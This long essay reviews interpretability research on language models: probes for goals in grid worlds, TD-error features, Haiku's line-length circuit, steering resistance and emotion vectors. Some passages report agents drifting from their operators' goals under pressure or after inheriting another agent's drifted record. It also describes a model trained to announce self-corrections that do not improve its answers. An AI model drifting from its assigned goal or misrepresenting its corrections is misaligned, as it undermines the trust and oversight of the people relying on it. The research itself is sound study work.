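The maps were partly right. A small nonlinear probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on grids with 11 squares per side. It labelled the goal's true square as "goal" 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. The probe recovered walls much less well.

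Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly because a linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent on the 11-square grids. The design of the probe could also explain this result. To decide whether a square contains the goal, the probe has to compare the square's coordinates with the goal's position. A linear probe can only add up separate contributions from the coordinates and the activations, so it would do badly even if the activations encoded the goal's position linearly. A fairer test would train a linear probe to output the goal's two coordinates. When Arghal and colleagues probed for the distance to the goal, which doesn't require such a comparison, linear probes explained slightly more of the variance than nonlinear ones.

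The researchers then asked whether the decoded maps could explain the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of these mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better overall, with an average of 86.9 per cent optimal on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one. Testing whether the decoded maps capture the model's own errors would require comparing them with maps that contain random errors of the same size.

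The researchers also moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid so that a different move became correct, then patched activations from one version into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where their probes had worked. Patching all layers at once did change the move, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the action. But replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt, so that result doesn't help locate the goal inside the model. In the cheese-seeking maze network, by contrast, changing a single activation could redirect the agent.

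### Keys and doors

In some of Arghal's grids, the model had to collect a key and open a locked door before it could reach the goal. It succeeded every time, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. This is limited evidence that a language model can handle one goal inside another, because the prompt gave the necessary order (get the key, go to the door, then go to the goal). The model was also told at every step whether the agent was carrying the key, so it didn't have to work out the subgoal or remember its progress.

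The model's behaviour was less sensible when the key had no use. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games, and that the stated goal didn't fully suppress this association.

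A researcher who found "distance to the key" in the activations could misinterpret it whether or not the task included a door. The key is a step towards something else when there is a door, as hot boiler water is a step towards a warm room, but the model may also go for the key when there is no door and the key has no role in the task. The probe might look equally accurate in both cases. To distinguish them, she would have to remove the door in the middle of a run and see whether the model still went for the key. Arghal and colleagues tested only behaviour in the key tasks, so their work doesn't show how the model represents a subgoal.

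### A learning signal from small agents

The prediction error in reinforcement learning is a quantity that researchers knew from small learners and then found in a language model. An agent that uses temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the agent expected 2 points, received none and arrived somewhere worth 5, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0 + 4.5 - 2 = 2.5$, and it should raise its estimate. This is an error in a prediction about reward, unlike the error in a feedback loop.

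In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B. The model played a game with two choices per round. The first choice led to one of two states, and the second earned points. The model's weights stayed fixed, but it learned to score well from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. An agent that learns by temporal differences matched the model's choices better than one that considers only immediate reward.

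The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers, using activations from the game, and compared the features with the errors a simulated learner would have made. The best feature had a correlation of 0.58 with those errors, accounting for about a third of their variance. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, the model scored worse and behaved less like a temporal-difference learner. Zeroing the least correlated feature didn't have this effect. A randomly chosen feature of similar strength would have been a stricter control, since the least correlated feature may rarely be active.

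This result makes toy systems look more useful than the grid-world probes do. The simulated learner gave Demircan and colleagues a hypothesis and a value for the error at every step, which nobody could have read off Llama's text. Researchers could likewise fit a toy controller to an agent's behaviour and search the agent's activations for the quantities the controller computes. But the autoencoders were task-specific, and Demircan and colleagues studied only one language model in detail.

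In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of separate learners on a 5 × 5 grid. Its activations again contained features that correlated with the temporal-difference error, at 0.75 or higher for the four that the researchers ablated. The errors were those of the learners, and Llama wasn't seeking the reward. A similar signal in a coding agent could therefore concern the agent's own progress or that of someone else, such as a user whose work it is reading.

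### The parts of the loop that are text

Unlike a recurrent network, a language-model agent carries its memory between steps as text. Software often stores activations from earlier text to save time, but could recompute them from that text. In all three control experiments, the researchers supplied much of the feedback loop in the prompt.

| | Heater and fan | BioBlue | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
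| Target | Set point, given every minute | Target levels | The letter G and its meaning |
| Current state | Temperature, given every minute | Current levels | The letter A on the full grid |
| Error | Defined in words | Reflected in the penalties | Not stated |
| Earlier steps | Some earlier settings | Full history | Not needed |

If the set point in the box is 26 °C at both minute 30 and minute 31, the model reads the number again in the next prompt. A probe may recover the target during each forward pass, but the harness, the box and the text connect one pass to the next, so even a perfect account of a single pass would leave out most of the loop.

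Models also write down part of their own computation. After GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned, its next move was almost certain, but a decoder that Arghal and colleagues trained on activations from the end of the reasoning predicted that move only 66.5 per cent of the time. The model had probably written the decision in its reasoning and could read it from there when it produced the answer, so the activations at the last few tokens didn't need to encode it.

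Reasoning also reduced the accuracy of the decoded maps, from about 75 per cent to 60 per cent. Predictions of the next move improved from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, but sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues think that the model's representations shift from the layout of the grid to the immediate choice. Alternatively, the model may no longer need the map in those activations once it has written out a route. In either case, a researcher who probed only after the reasoning would underestimate what the model had worked out about the grid.

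A model may use its history poorly even when that history is in the prompt. In another version of the task, Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares until the agent came near them, and gave the model the full conversation as a record of what it had done. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. It rarely referred to its past actions in its reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. The researchers left this version of the task to future work. A probe for the unexplored squares would have been especially informative here, because the current view no longer shows which squares those are.

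One advantage of text over activations is that anyone can read and edit it. To find out which statement of the target an agent follows, a researcher can change the set point in the prompt and leave the old one in the agent's notes. To run the same test on the toy heater, the researcher would first have to find the two copies of the set point in its activations.

### When the history outweighs the goal

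An agent can drift from a goal even while its prompt still states that goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures this over more than 100,000 tokens. The study gave agents a goal, then exposed them to competing goals or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the original one, and compared their behaviour with a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure. Further experiments link the drift to a tendency to match patterns, which grows as the context gets longer. This tendency resembles the self-imitation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose.

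More recent models resist direct pressure better. In a stock-trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their goal, maximising the profits of a fictional hedge fund, even under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and did not correct course. This matters for any system in which one model continues another's work.

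A toy controller whose target is an input has no record of earlier behaviour to imitate. If it stops holding the target, a researcher can suspect the target signal, the reading or the rule connecting them. If a language-model agent drifts, she must also consider competing goals implied by the record. A probe that still recovers "maximise profits" after the agent has drifted may be detecting only the instruction. To identify the goal the agent acts on, she would need a probe trained on cases where the instruction and the behaviour conflict, or an intervention that changes what the agent does.

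### Explaining a whole trajectory

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that researchers need methods designed for whole trajectories. They distinguish surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket in a command, from trajectory-level failures, in which each output looks fine but the plan is wrong. They think current methods can partly explain surface-level failures, but that trajectory-level failures violate three assumptions those methods rely on.

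One assumption is that a few components or positions cause the behaviour. Another is that the researcher can compare two runs that differ in only one respect, which becomes difficult when each action changes the next input. The last is that everything relevant happens inside the model, which Aghzal and colleagues call a closed-system assumption (almost the opposite of a closed loop). A website might change between two visits, so that the same computation succeeds the first time and fails the second. And if an agent makes a mistake at one step but fails only ten steps later, an analysis of the last step will miss the mistake.

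Their case study concerns web agents that try to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose each action from a list, but 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions weren't on it. The researchers tried strengthening some attention heads and weakening some feed-forward layers. Their best combination fixed only 8.9 per cent of the invalid actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. They also tried to build matched pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list, but the model then produced an invalid action only 38 per cent of the time, and the two runs soon had little in common.

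A linear probe did better. Before the model had written anything, the probe could rank a random invalid case above a random valid one 80 per cent of the time. Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has already committed itself to an invalid action. The probe might also be detecting pages on which such mistakes are likely, for instance because they lack a search box. Steering along the direction of a probe trained slightly later, where the model starts to name the page element, fixed 85 per cent of invalid actions and spoiled 7 per cent of valid ones. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list, steering fixed only 58 per cent. The direction therefore depended partly on the layout of the list. (Other researchers have found that probes can also fail as the context grows longer.)

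The case study supports their doubts about locating a behaviour in a few components more than it supports their claim about trajectories, because each invalid action is a mistake at one step, and the probe and the steering worked within that step. Their objection about comparing runs is stronger, but it applies mainly to live websites. In a grid world or a simulated heater box, a researcher can save the state, change one sentence and run both versions with the same random numbers. The runs will still diverge, but she will know that the changed sentence caused the difference.

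Aghzal and colleagues point out that no interpretability benchmark for agents exists. They want one that specifies the environment, the range of trajectories, the failure and what triggered it. The two-level task in BioBlue could be a starting point, because the environment is a few lines of arithmetic and the failure begins at an identifiable step. A researcher could cause some of the failures by inserting a run of increasing actions into the history, then check whether an interpretability method traces the failure back to the inserted text.

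## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length

In the control tasks so far, researchers wrote the target into the prompt, but language models also have to follow unstated limits. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line will end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this. The task looks a lot like a toy controller's because it has a measurable quantity (the characters so far in the line), a limit (the width) and an action (starting a new line).

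In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the text stops 42 characters into a line, after the words "also called". Eight characters are left, but the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so it belongs on a new line. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. In a matching example, the next word is "tin", which fits. The input contains none of these lengths, because tokens are integers and nothing in the text marks the fiftieth column.

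### From token lengths to a newline

The vector that Haiku looks up for each token encodes how many characters the token has. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, then turn these lengths into a count of the characters in the line so far. For the first few tokens of a line, each of the important heads in the first layer attends only to the last newline. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, so its output depends on how far into the line the model is.

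One of these heads attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight tokens. At an average of four characters per token, it contributes an estimate of about 16 characters early in the line and up to 48 later, corrected if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five such heads together account for 93 per cent of the variance in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues add in the 2026 version of their paper that attention affects the count four times as much as the feed-forward blocks do, which is why they left those blocks out of their account.

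At each newline, Haiku seems to use a similar procedure to count the characters since the previous newline, which gives it the width of the line that just ended. The researchers don't know how it combines the widths of several lines. It might take the longest, or an average that favours recent ones.

The model then compares the count with the width. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and it attends most to tokens whose keys point in the same direction as the query. In boundary heads, as the researchers call them, the query encodes the count and the key encodes the width. Before these heads act, the directions for count and width are loosely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head rotates them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends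 strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width.

Haiku has several boundary heads, each tuned to a different distance from the end of the line. A single head would give nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances.

Late in the network, Haiku represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the predicted next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A newline is needed when the word is longer than the space, so a flat boundary can separate positions that need a newline from those that don't. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It scored a random position that needed a newline higher than a random one that didn't 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arose because Haiku predicted a different word from the one in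 the text.

The space remaining on the line corresponds to the error in a feedback loop. The toy heater computes its error with a single subtraction, whereas Haiku computes the space remaining by rotating two sets of vectors in several attention heads.

### A count that lies on a curve

A linear probe on activations from an early layer explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count, but Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku stores the count along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and capturing 95 per cent of the variance in the resulting 150 points takes six dimensions. Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold because a single number specifies a point's position on it.

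The researchers also used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million features. Ten of these features tracked the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlapped and grew wider at higher counts. Usually two features were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a more exact position on the curve.

A simplified version of the curve is a helix:

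$$i \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{T},\ \frac{i}{T}\right)$$

The last coordinate rises steadily with the count $i$, so a linear probe can read the count from it. Suppose $T$ is 300 and a researcher steers along that coordinate to change the count from 42 to 60. The coordinate rises from 0.14 to 0.20, but the angle stays at 50 degrees instead of changing to 72, so any part of the model that uses the angle still receives a count of 42. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, she might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the count at all. Ablating the probe's direction could mislead her in the same way, because it would also leave the angle intact.

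The angle is useful to the model because attention heads work with dot products. If Haiku stored the count and the width as single numbers along a line, a dot product would multiply them. A count of 45 would score 2,250 in a line of width 50 and 4,500 in a line of width 100, so the head would attend more strongly to the newline when the line was less than half full. With angles, a head can rotate the count forward by a few characters, $\varepsilon$, and compute

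$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i + \varepsilon - k)}{T}$$

for a width of $k$. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the same count of 45 now scores 1 in the narrower line and 0.5 in the wider one.

A curve also fits many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve like the one in Haiku. So a toy system without language can help explain a language model's geometry, but only if it shares the relevant constraint, which here is a shortage of dimensions. The toy heater has no such shortage and can represent temperature along a line, where a linear probe is the right tool and steering along the probe's direction should work. Success in the heater would not reveal problems these methods might have on a curve.

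Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that the shape matters. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", and it answered 36.3 per cent correctly. They then fine-tuned it to arrange its internal representations of the two numbers in a chosen shape, without training it on the answers. Circles, which resemble the wave codes that models use for numerals, raised accuracy to 73.3 per cent, and evenly spaced points on a line raised it to 60.5 per cent. Circular probes fitted on plain addition problems also worked reasonably well on the month questions, but linear probes failed.

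### Changing the count from inside

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first zeroed the activations in the curve's subspace at one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. Zeroing a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

They then edited the count in the "aluminum" example. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, the edit is

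$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change at the last token and a matching one at the token before it, in three adjacent early layers. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline. Similar experiments on the space remaining on the line, using a two-dimensional subspace, also worked.

The most convincing test requires no access to activations. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in output from the version-control program git, where a line count might restart. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of any line. As they expected, the heads attended to the inserted string as well as to the newline, which disrupted the newline prediction.

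The researchers compared 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few lowered it much more, nearly all of them pairs that occur in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to affect the prediction more. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku which of two lines was shorter.

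"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" calls these strings visual illusions. They resemble the candle beside the thermostat, since in both cases the system responds to a reading that no longer matches the true quantity.

### The first probes looked for the wrong quantities

The researchers first tried probes and patching, and made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they were training probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They didn't know to separate the two, didn't expect the model to represent the width only at newlines, and began with probes that looked for a single direction.

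This happened on a task where software can label every token correctly. Even with perfect labels, a researcher can choose a variable that the network doesn't use. In the toy heater, the target and the reading are separate inputs, so she is unlikely to confuse them.

The researchers made progress again with the crosscoder's features because they didn't have to name the quantities beforehand. But the features were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on text wrapped at known widths. One family tracked how much space was left at the end of a line, which helps predict the next word because that word must have been too long to fit. Someone who skimmed a few examples could easily have labelled these "newline features" and missed what they tracked.

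### Looking for the curve in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, therefore looked for the curve in seven open models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the count, and measured how often the models predicted a newline where one was due.

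| Model | Variance explained by the best probe | Best layer | Newlines predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 11 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 5 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 5 | Not given |
| Pythia-160m | 74% | 3 | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 72% | 6 | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49% | 18 | 64–75% across the family |
| GPT-2 | 36% | 6 | 12–20% across the family |

Where the probes did well, the average activations followed a smooth curve. Sparse autoencoder features in Llama and Gemma-2 covered this curve with overlapping ranges, as in Haiku. GPT-2's curve was much less orderly. Even its largest version predicted fewer newlines than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain which models learn the task. The researchers suspect that differences in the training text are responsible.

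The probe did slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, although the larger one predicted newlines far more often. The smaller model evidently has a readable count, but it may fail to compare the count with the width or to predict the next word. A probe for the controlled variable would not reveal this difference.

Three dimensions captured most of the curve in nearly all the open models, compared with six in Haiku, and none of their probes explained as much variance as Haiku's. Sinii and Balagansky also stress that their probes never worked best in the first two layers, while Anthropic found the count very early in Haiku. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Haiku's probes also became more precise over its first four layers.

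The single width of 150 is a bigger problem because the space remaining is always 150 minus the count. A probe for the count would therefore do just as well on activations that encode only the space remaining. The fitted curves completed a turn about every 155 characters in the three strongest models, but testing one width can't show whether that period is fixed or scales with line width. The newline scores are also generous because they cover only places where a newline was due, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would get a perfect score. The whole study is correlational, as its authors say of their probes.

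Todd and colleagues provide better evidence for one of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B. They too found the count most readable at layer 5, where a linear probe explained 86 per cent of the variance and three dimensions captured 96.8 per cent of the curve. They also fitted their probes on text of width 150, but they ablated the curve at several widths, which made the model's line breaks much worse at each one. Ablating three random dimensions made no difference.

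Llama's line breaks missed the correct place by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this error to 4.6, and fine-tuning that only pulled the count towards an ideal helix reduced it to 7.3. But copying the improved helix from either fine-tuned model into the original one reduced the error only to 12.9, at most a tenth of the improvement from fine-tuning. Copying other small sets of dimensions, or activations from later layers, recovered much more. Llama therefore needs something in the helix's three dimensions to break lines properly, but most of its errors have another source, so a researcher who found the helix would have found only part of what determines the behaviour.

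A third item, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), is an unfinished web page by the first author of the seven-model study. It has the placeholders "lala1", "lala2" and "lala3" where the findings should be, so it doesn't count as a replication.

All this work on open models concentrates on the count. The evidence that a model compares the count with the line width, the step most like a controller's comparator, still comes mainly from Anthropic's study of its own model. Some support comes from a related task in which a model must end a sentence at a stated length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies three attention heads whose combined output, drawn from the words that state the length, peaks just before the target. Todd and colleagues consider this circuitry similar to Haiku's.

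### Other quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves representing bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models. They report one-dimensional curves for bracket depth and table columns, more dimensions for indentation, and no orderly curve for the size of numbers.

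The result for table columns is fairly solid, since probes identified the column correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. The result for brackets is weak, because probes were over 99 per cent accurate on their training data but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on new data. In one Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, with depth 0 far away, so a single dimension would capture most of the variance even if the model distinguished only "outside brackets" from "inside". Bassi and Tomar suggest that simple curves appear when the quantity can be read from a single token, but a closing bracket doesn't show how many others are still open. Their ablations show that the dimensions they found matter to a probe, but not whether the model uses them.

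Representations of other quantities vary in shape, so a researcher can't assume either a curve or a line. In *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, Llama 3.2 1B's representation of a parameter it has to infer from a list of numbers follows a curve. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that some ordered sets of words, such as adjectives for size, roughly follow a line in a language model, with a separate subspace for each set.

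### How much the task resembles control

A line's width is a limit rather than a set point. The heater corrects the room's temperature whenever it falls below the target, but a line of 43 characters needs no correction if the next word is too long to fit. The character count rises towards the limit and returns to zero at each new line, and Haiku never holds it at a fixed value. Line length could still count as controlled in the broader sense of keeping a quantity within limits despite disturbances.

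Gurnee and colleagues took existing prose, removed the newlines and put new ones in at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted each next token, but the next token it received came from the prepared text regardless of its prediction. The study therefore can't show that Haiku controls line length using feedback from its own output. The toy equivalent would be giving the heater network recorded temperatures from a room it doesn't heat. The prepared text did help with probing, because the character count and line width varied widely and separately, whereas a probe can't decode a set point that stays fixed.

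When a model writes the text itself, its mistakes become part of the evidence it uses to estimate line width. Suppose it averages the length of the latest line with its previous estimate, and one line of 60 characters appears in a document with lines of 50. The estimate rises to 55. If the next lines come from prepared text of width 50 (open loop), the estimate falls to 52.5 and then to 51.25. If the model writes the next line to fit its own estimate (closed loop), that line has about 55 characters and the error persists, ignoring the gaps that whole words leave at the ends of lines. Nobody has yet established which rule Haiku uses, so it may not behave this way, but a researcher could test this by letting the model continue a document after one overlong line.

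The researchers also knew in advance that the task required a count and a limit, and they could generate as much labelled text as they liked. They chose line breaking partly because it is common in training data and models do it well, which they suspect is why the mechanism is so tidy. Even so, they could describe the geometry only for the steps that involve numbers, and relied on individual features for the steps that choose the next word. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and gets difficult when a concept has no obvious scale.

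## Controlled variables that nobody specified

Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, a researcher studying a language model in ordinary use doesn't know in advance which quantities its task requires. She has to propose the variables, and the model may not be holding any of them near a target.

Researchers could look for these variables with the test for the controlled variable, which disturbs a candidate variable and checks whether the system opposes the disturbance. Steering can serve as the disturbance because the researcher chooses its direction and strength and can keep applying it while the model writes.

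### Pushing a model off topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet. As each model answered, they added the direction of one unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to its activations at every token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Without steering, the models averaged about 90.

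In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions while it explained probability. Its answer began with standing, sitting and lying. Then the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, mostly keeping to probability even though the steering was still on. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which judged the answers, gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

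Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 answers. Its last attempt scored higher than its first in about half of those, or 3.8 per cent of all answers. The other four models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) each restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of answers and improved by doing so in fewer than 1 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

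The judge counts only explicit restarts, so a model that drifted back to the question without comment would score as if it had never recovered. Another judge looked for silent recoveries, but the answers it rated 8 or more out of 10 got an average of 3.3 from a human.

The judge found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so these models don't seem to restart routinely. Restarts also don't depend on autoencoder features. When the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from random Wikipedia article titles, the model recovered in 3.6 per cent of answers, though this test covered only 278.

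### What triggers a correction

McKenzie and colleagues tested what triggers a restart by taking off-topic openings that Llama had written under steering and giving them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. When the model was steered throughout on the same questions, it restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, even if the model doesn't detect the steering in its activations.

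This result weakens the case for an internal monitor, but it is compatible with feedback control. A thermostat senses only the temperature of the room, not the open window that changes it. Similarly, if the model is holding its answer near the topic, one would expect it to sense the error in the text it has already written. Steering may also distort that sensing, since it acts on activations the model uses to read its own text. That would explain why the steered model restarted less often, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

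It is harder to explain why the answer stays on topic after the restart, with the steering still on. The model could be continuing the on-topic text it has just written. The researchers examined this in 447 episodes, using a separate relevance score. Steered answers scored 8.7 with no opening text and 30.4 when they continued a clean on-topic opening, while the text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

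The other half of the advantage is weak evidence of active resistance. The researchers picked these episodes because the correction improved the answer, and they apparently did not filter the other continuations this way, so that selection could explain part of this half. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that the model's own corrective wording may simply be better context than a generic opening.

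### What would make this regulation

The average relevance of the steered answers can't show how well Llama controls its topic, because the researchers set the steering strength to produce that average. If the model had resisted more, they would have steered it harder. The test for the controlled variable requires an estimate of how far relevance would fall without feedback.

A researcher could get that estimate by hiding the model's earlier answer text from its attention, so that it couldn't detect the drift. Suppose the same steering lowered relevance from 90 to 10 with the text hidden, but only to 30 with it visible. Feedback would then have cancelled 20 of the 80 points, or a quarter of the disturbance. The researcher would also need unsteered runs with the text hidden, because hiding it would probably lower relevance by itself.

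Relevance is an awkward set point because it has a maximum, so an answer can only fall short of it. A quantity that can be too high or too low would be more informative. For instance, a user might ask for one cooking example per paragraph, and the researcher could boost a cooking feature in some runs and suppress it in others. A controller would oppose both interventions, and it would settle at a new level if the user asked for two examples instead.

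The number of restarts is a poor measure of control. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7 per cent of answers, but each restart was about as likely to help as it was without the instruction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic self-corrections had the same effect, so a model can evidently learn to announce corrections without getting better at making them.

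Restart frequency also varied with steering strength, peaking slightly below the usual strength in a separate series of runs. A controller with limited output would produce this pattern, because weak steering leaves it little to correct and strong steering exceeds what it can correct. But strong steering also turns the text into gibberish, which would stop restarts whatever their cause.

### Why ablation can understate a component's role

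McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in the corrections by comparing Llama's activations on correctly matched questions and answers with its activations on shuffled pairs. This gave 26 features, which they set to zero during steering. They also tested the features on 20 new questions.

| Questions | Features ablated | Answers with a restart | Answers that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
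| Original | None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original | All 26 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original | Random features, similarly active | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New | None | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New | All 26 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| New | The 18 more active off topic | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| New | The 8 more active on topic | 4.6% | 2.9% |

On the original questions, the ablation cut restarts by 25 per cent, while ablating random features didn't reduce them. The evidence from the new questions is weaker than the paper claims. The paper reports that every ablation reduced recoveries by 30 to 45 per cent, but its own figures show a 24 per cent reduction when all 26 features were ablated. With about 240 answers per condition, that is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9, which could easily be chance. McKenzie and colleagues also didn't expect both groups of features to matter. If the features simply detected off-topic text, only the 18 that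 respond to it should have had an effect, so the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

Removing the features may cause only a 25 per cent reduction because other parts of the network normally contribute the rest, or because those parts do more than usual once the features are gone. The reduction therefore doesn't establish how much the features normally contribute. McKenzie and colleagues mention the "Hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023, in which later layers of a language model compensate when a researcher ablates a layer.

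The toy heater shows how ablation can mislead when the feedback loop is left running. Suppose two units in the network each supply half of its gain of 99, the target is 20 °C, and the room would settle at 0 °C without heating. With both units working, the room settles at 19.8 °C, and each unit contributes 9.9 degrees of heating. If a researcher ablates one unit, the room cools slightly, the error grows, and the other unit raises its output to 19.6 degrees, so the room settles at 19.6 °C. The temperature drops by only 0.2 degrees, even though the ablated unit had supplied half of the heating. To measure that unit's share, the researcher would have to break the loop by feeding the network a constant reading of 19.8 °C. Ablating the unit would then reduce the heating from 19.8 to 9.9 degrees.

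Within a single forward pass of a language model, there is no feedback to an ablated layer, but later layers read the altered residual stream and can respond to it. Suppose one layer adds 3 points to the score of the correct next token and a later layer adds 1. If ablating the earlier layer makes the later one add 3, the total falls only from 4 to 3, and the earlier layer appears to contribute 1 point instead of 3. If the later layer were held at its original output, the total would fall to 1, showing the earlier layer's full contribution.

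Compensation for an ablated component isn't proof of regulation. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each block, so removing one contribution increases the influence of the others, even if no component responds to the removal. An ablated model can also compensate while writing an answer by correcting mistakes in the text it has already written, which freezing a layer within one pass wouldn't prevent. To separate these effects, a researcher has to hold both the text and the later layers constant.

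### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering can also reveal variables that affect behaviour without any sign of resistance. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such variables in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They then averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token. If $\bar a_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

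$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar a_{e'}$$

Finally, they removed the directions that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral text, to make the vectors depend less on things unrelated to emotion.

Steering with these vectors changed what the model preferred and what it did. When the model chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's normal activity predicted the model's preferences.

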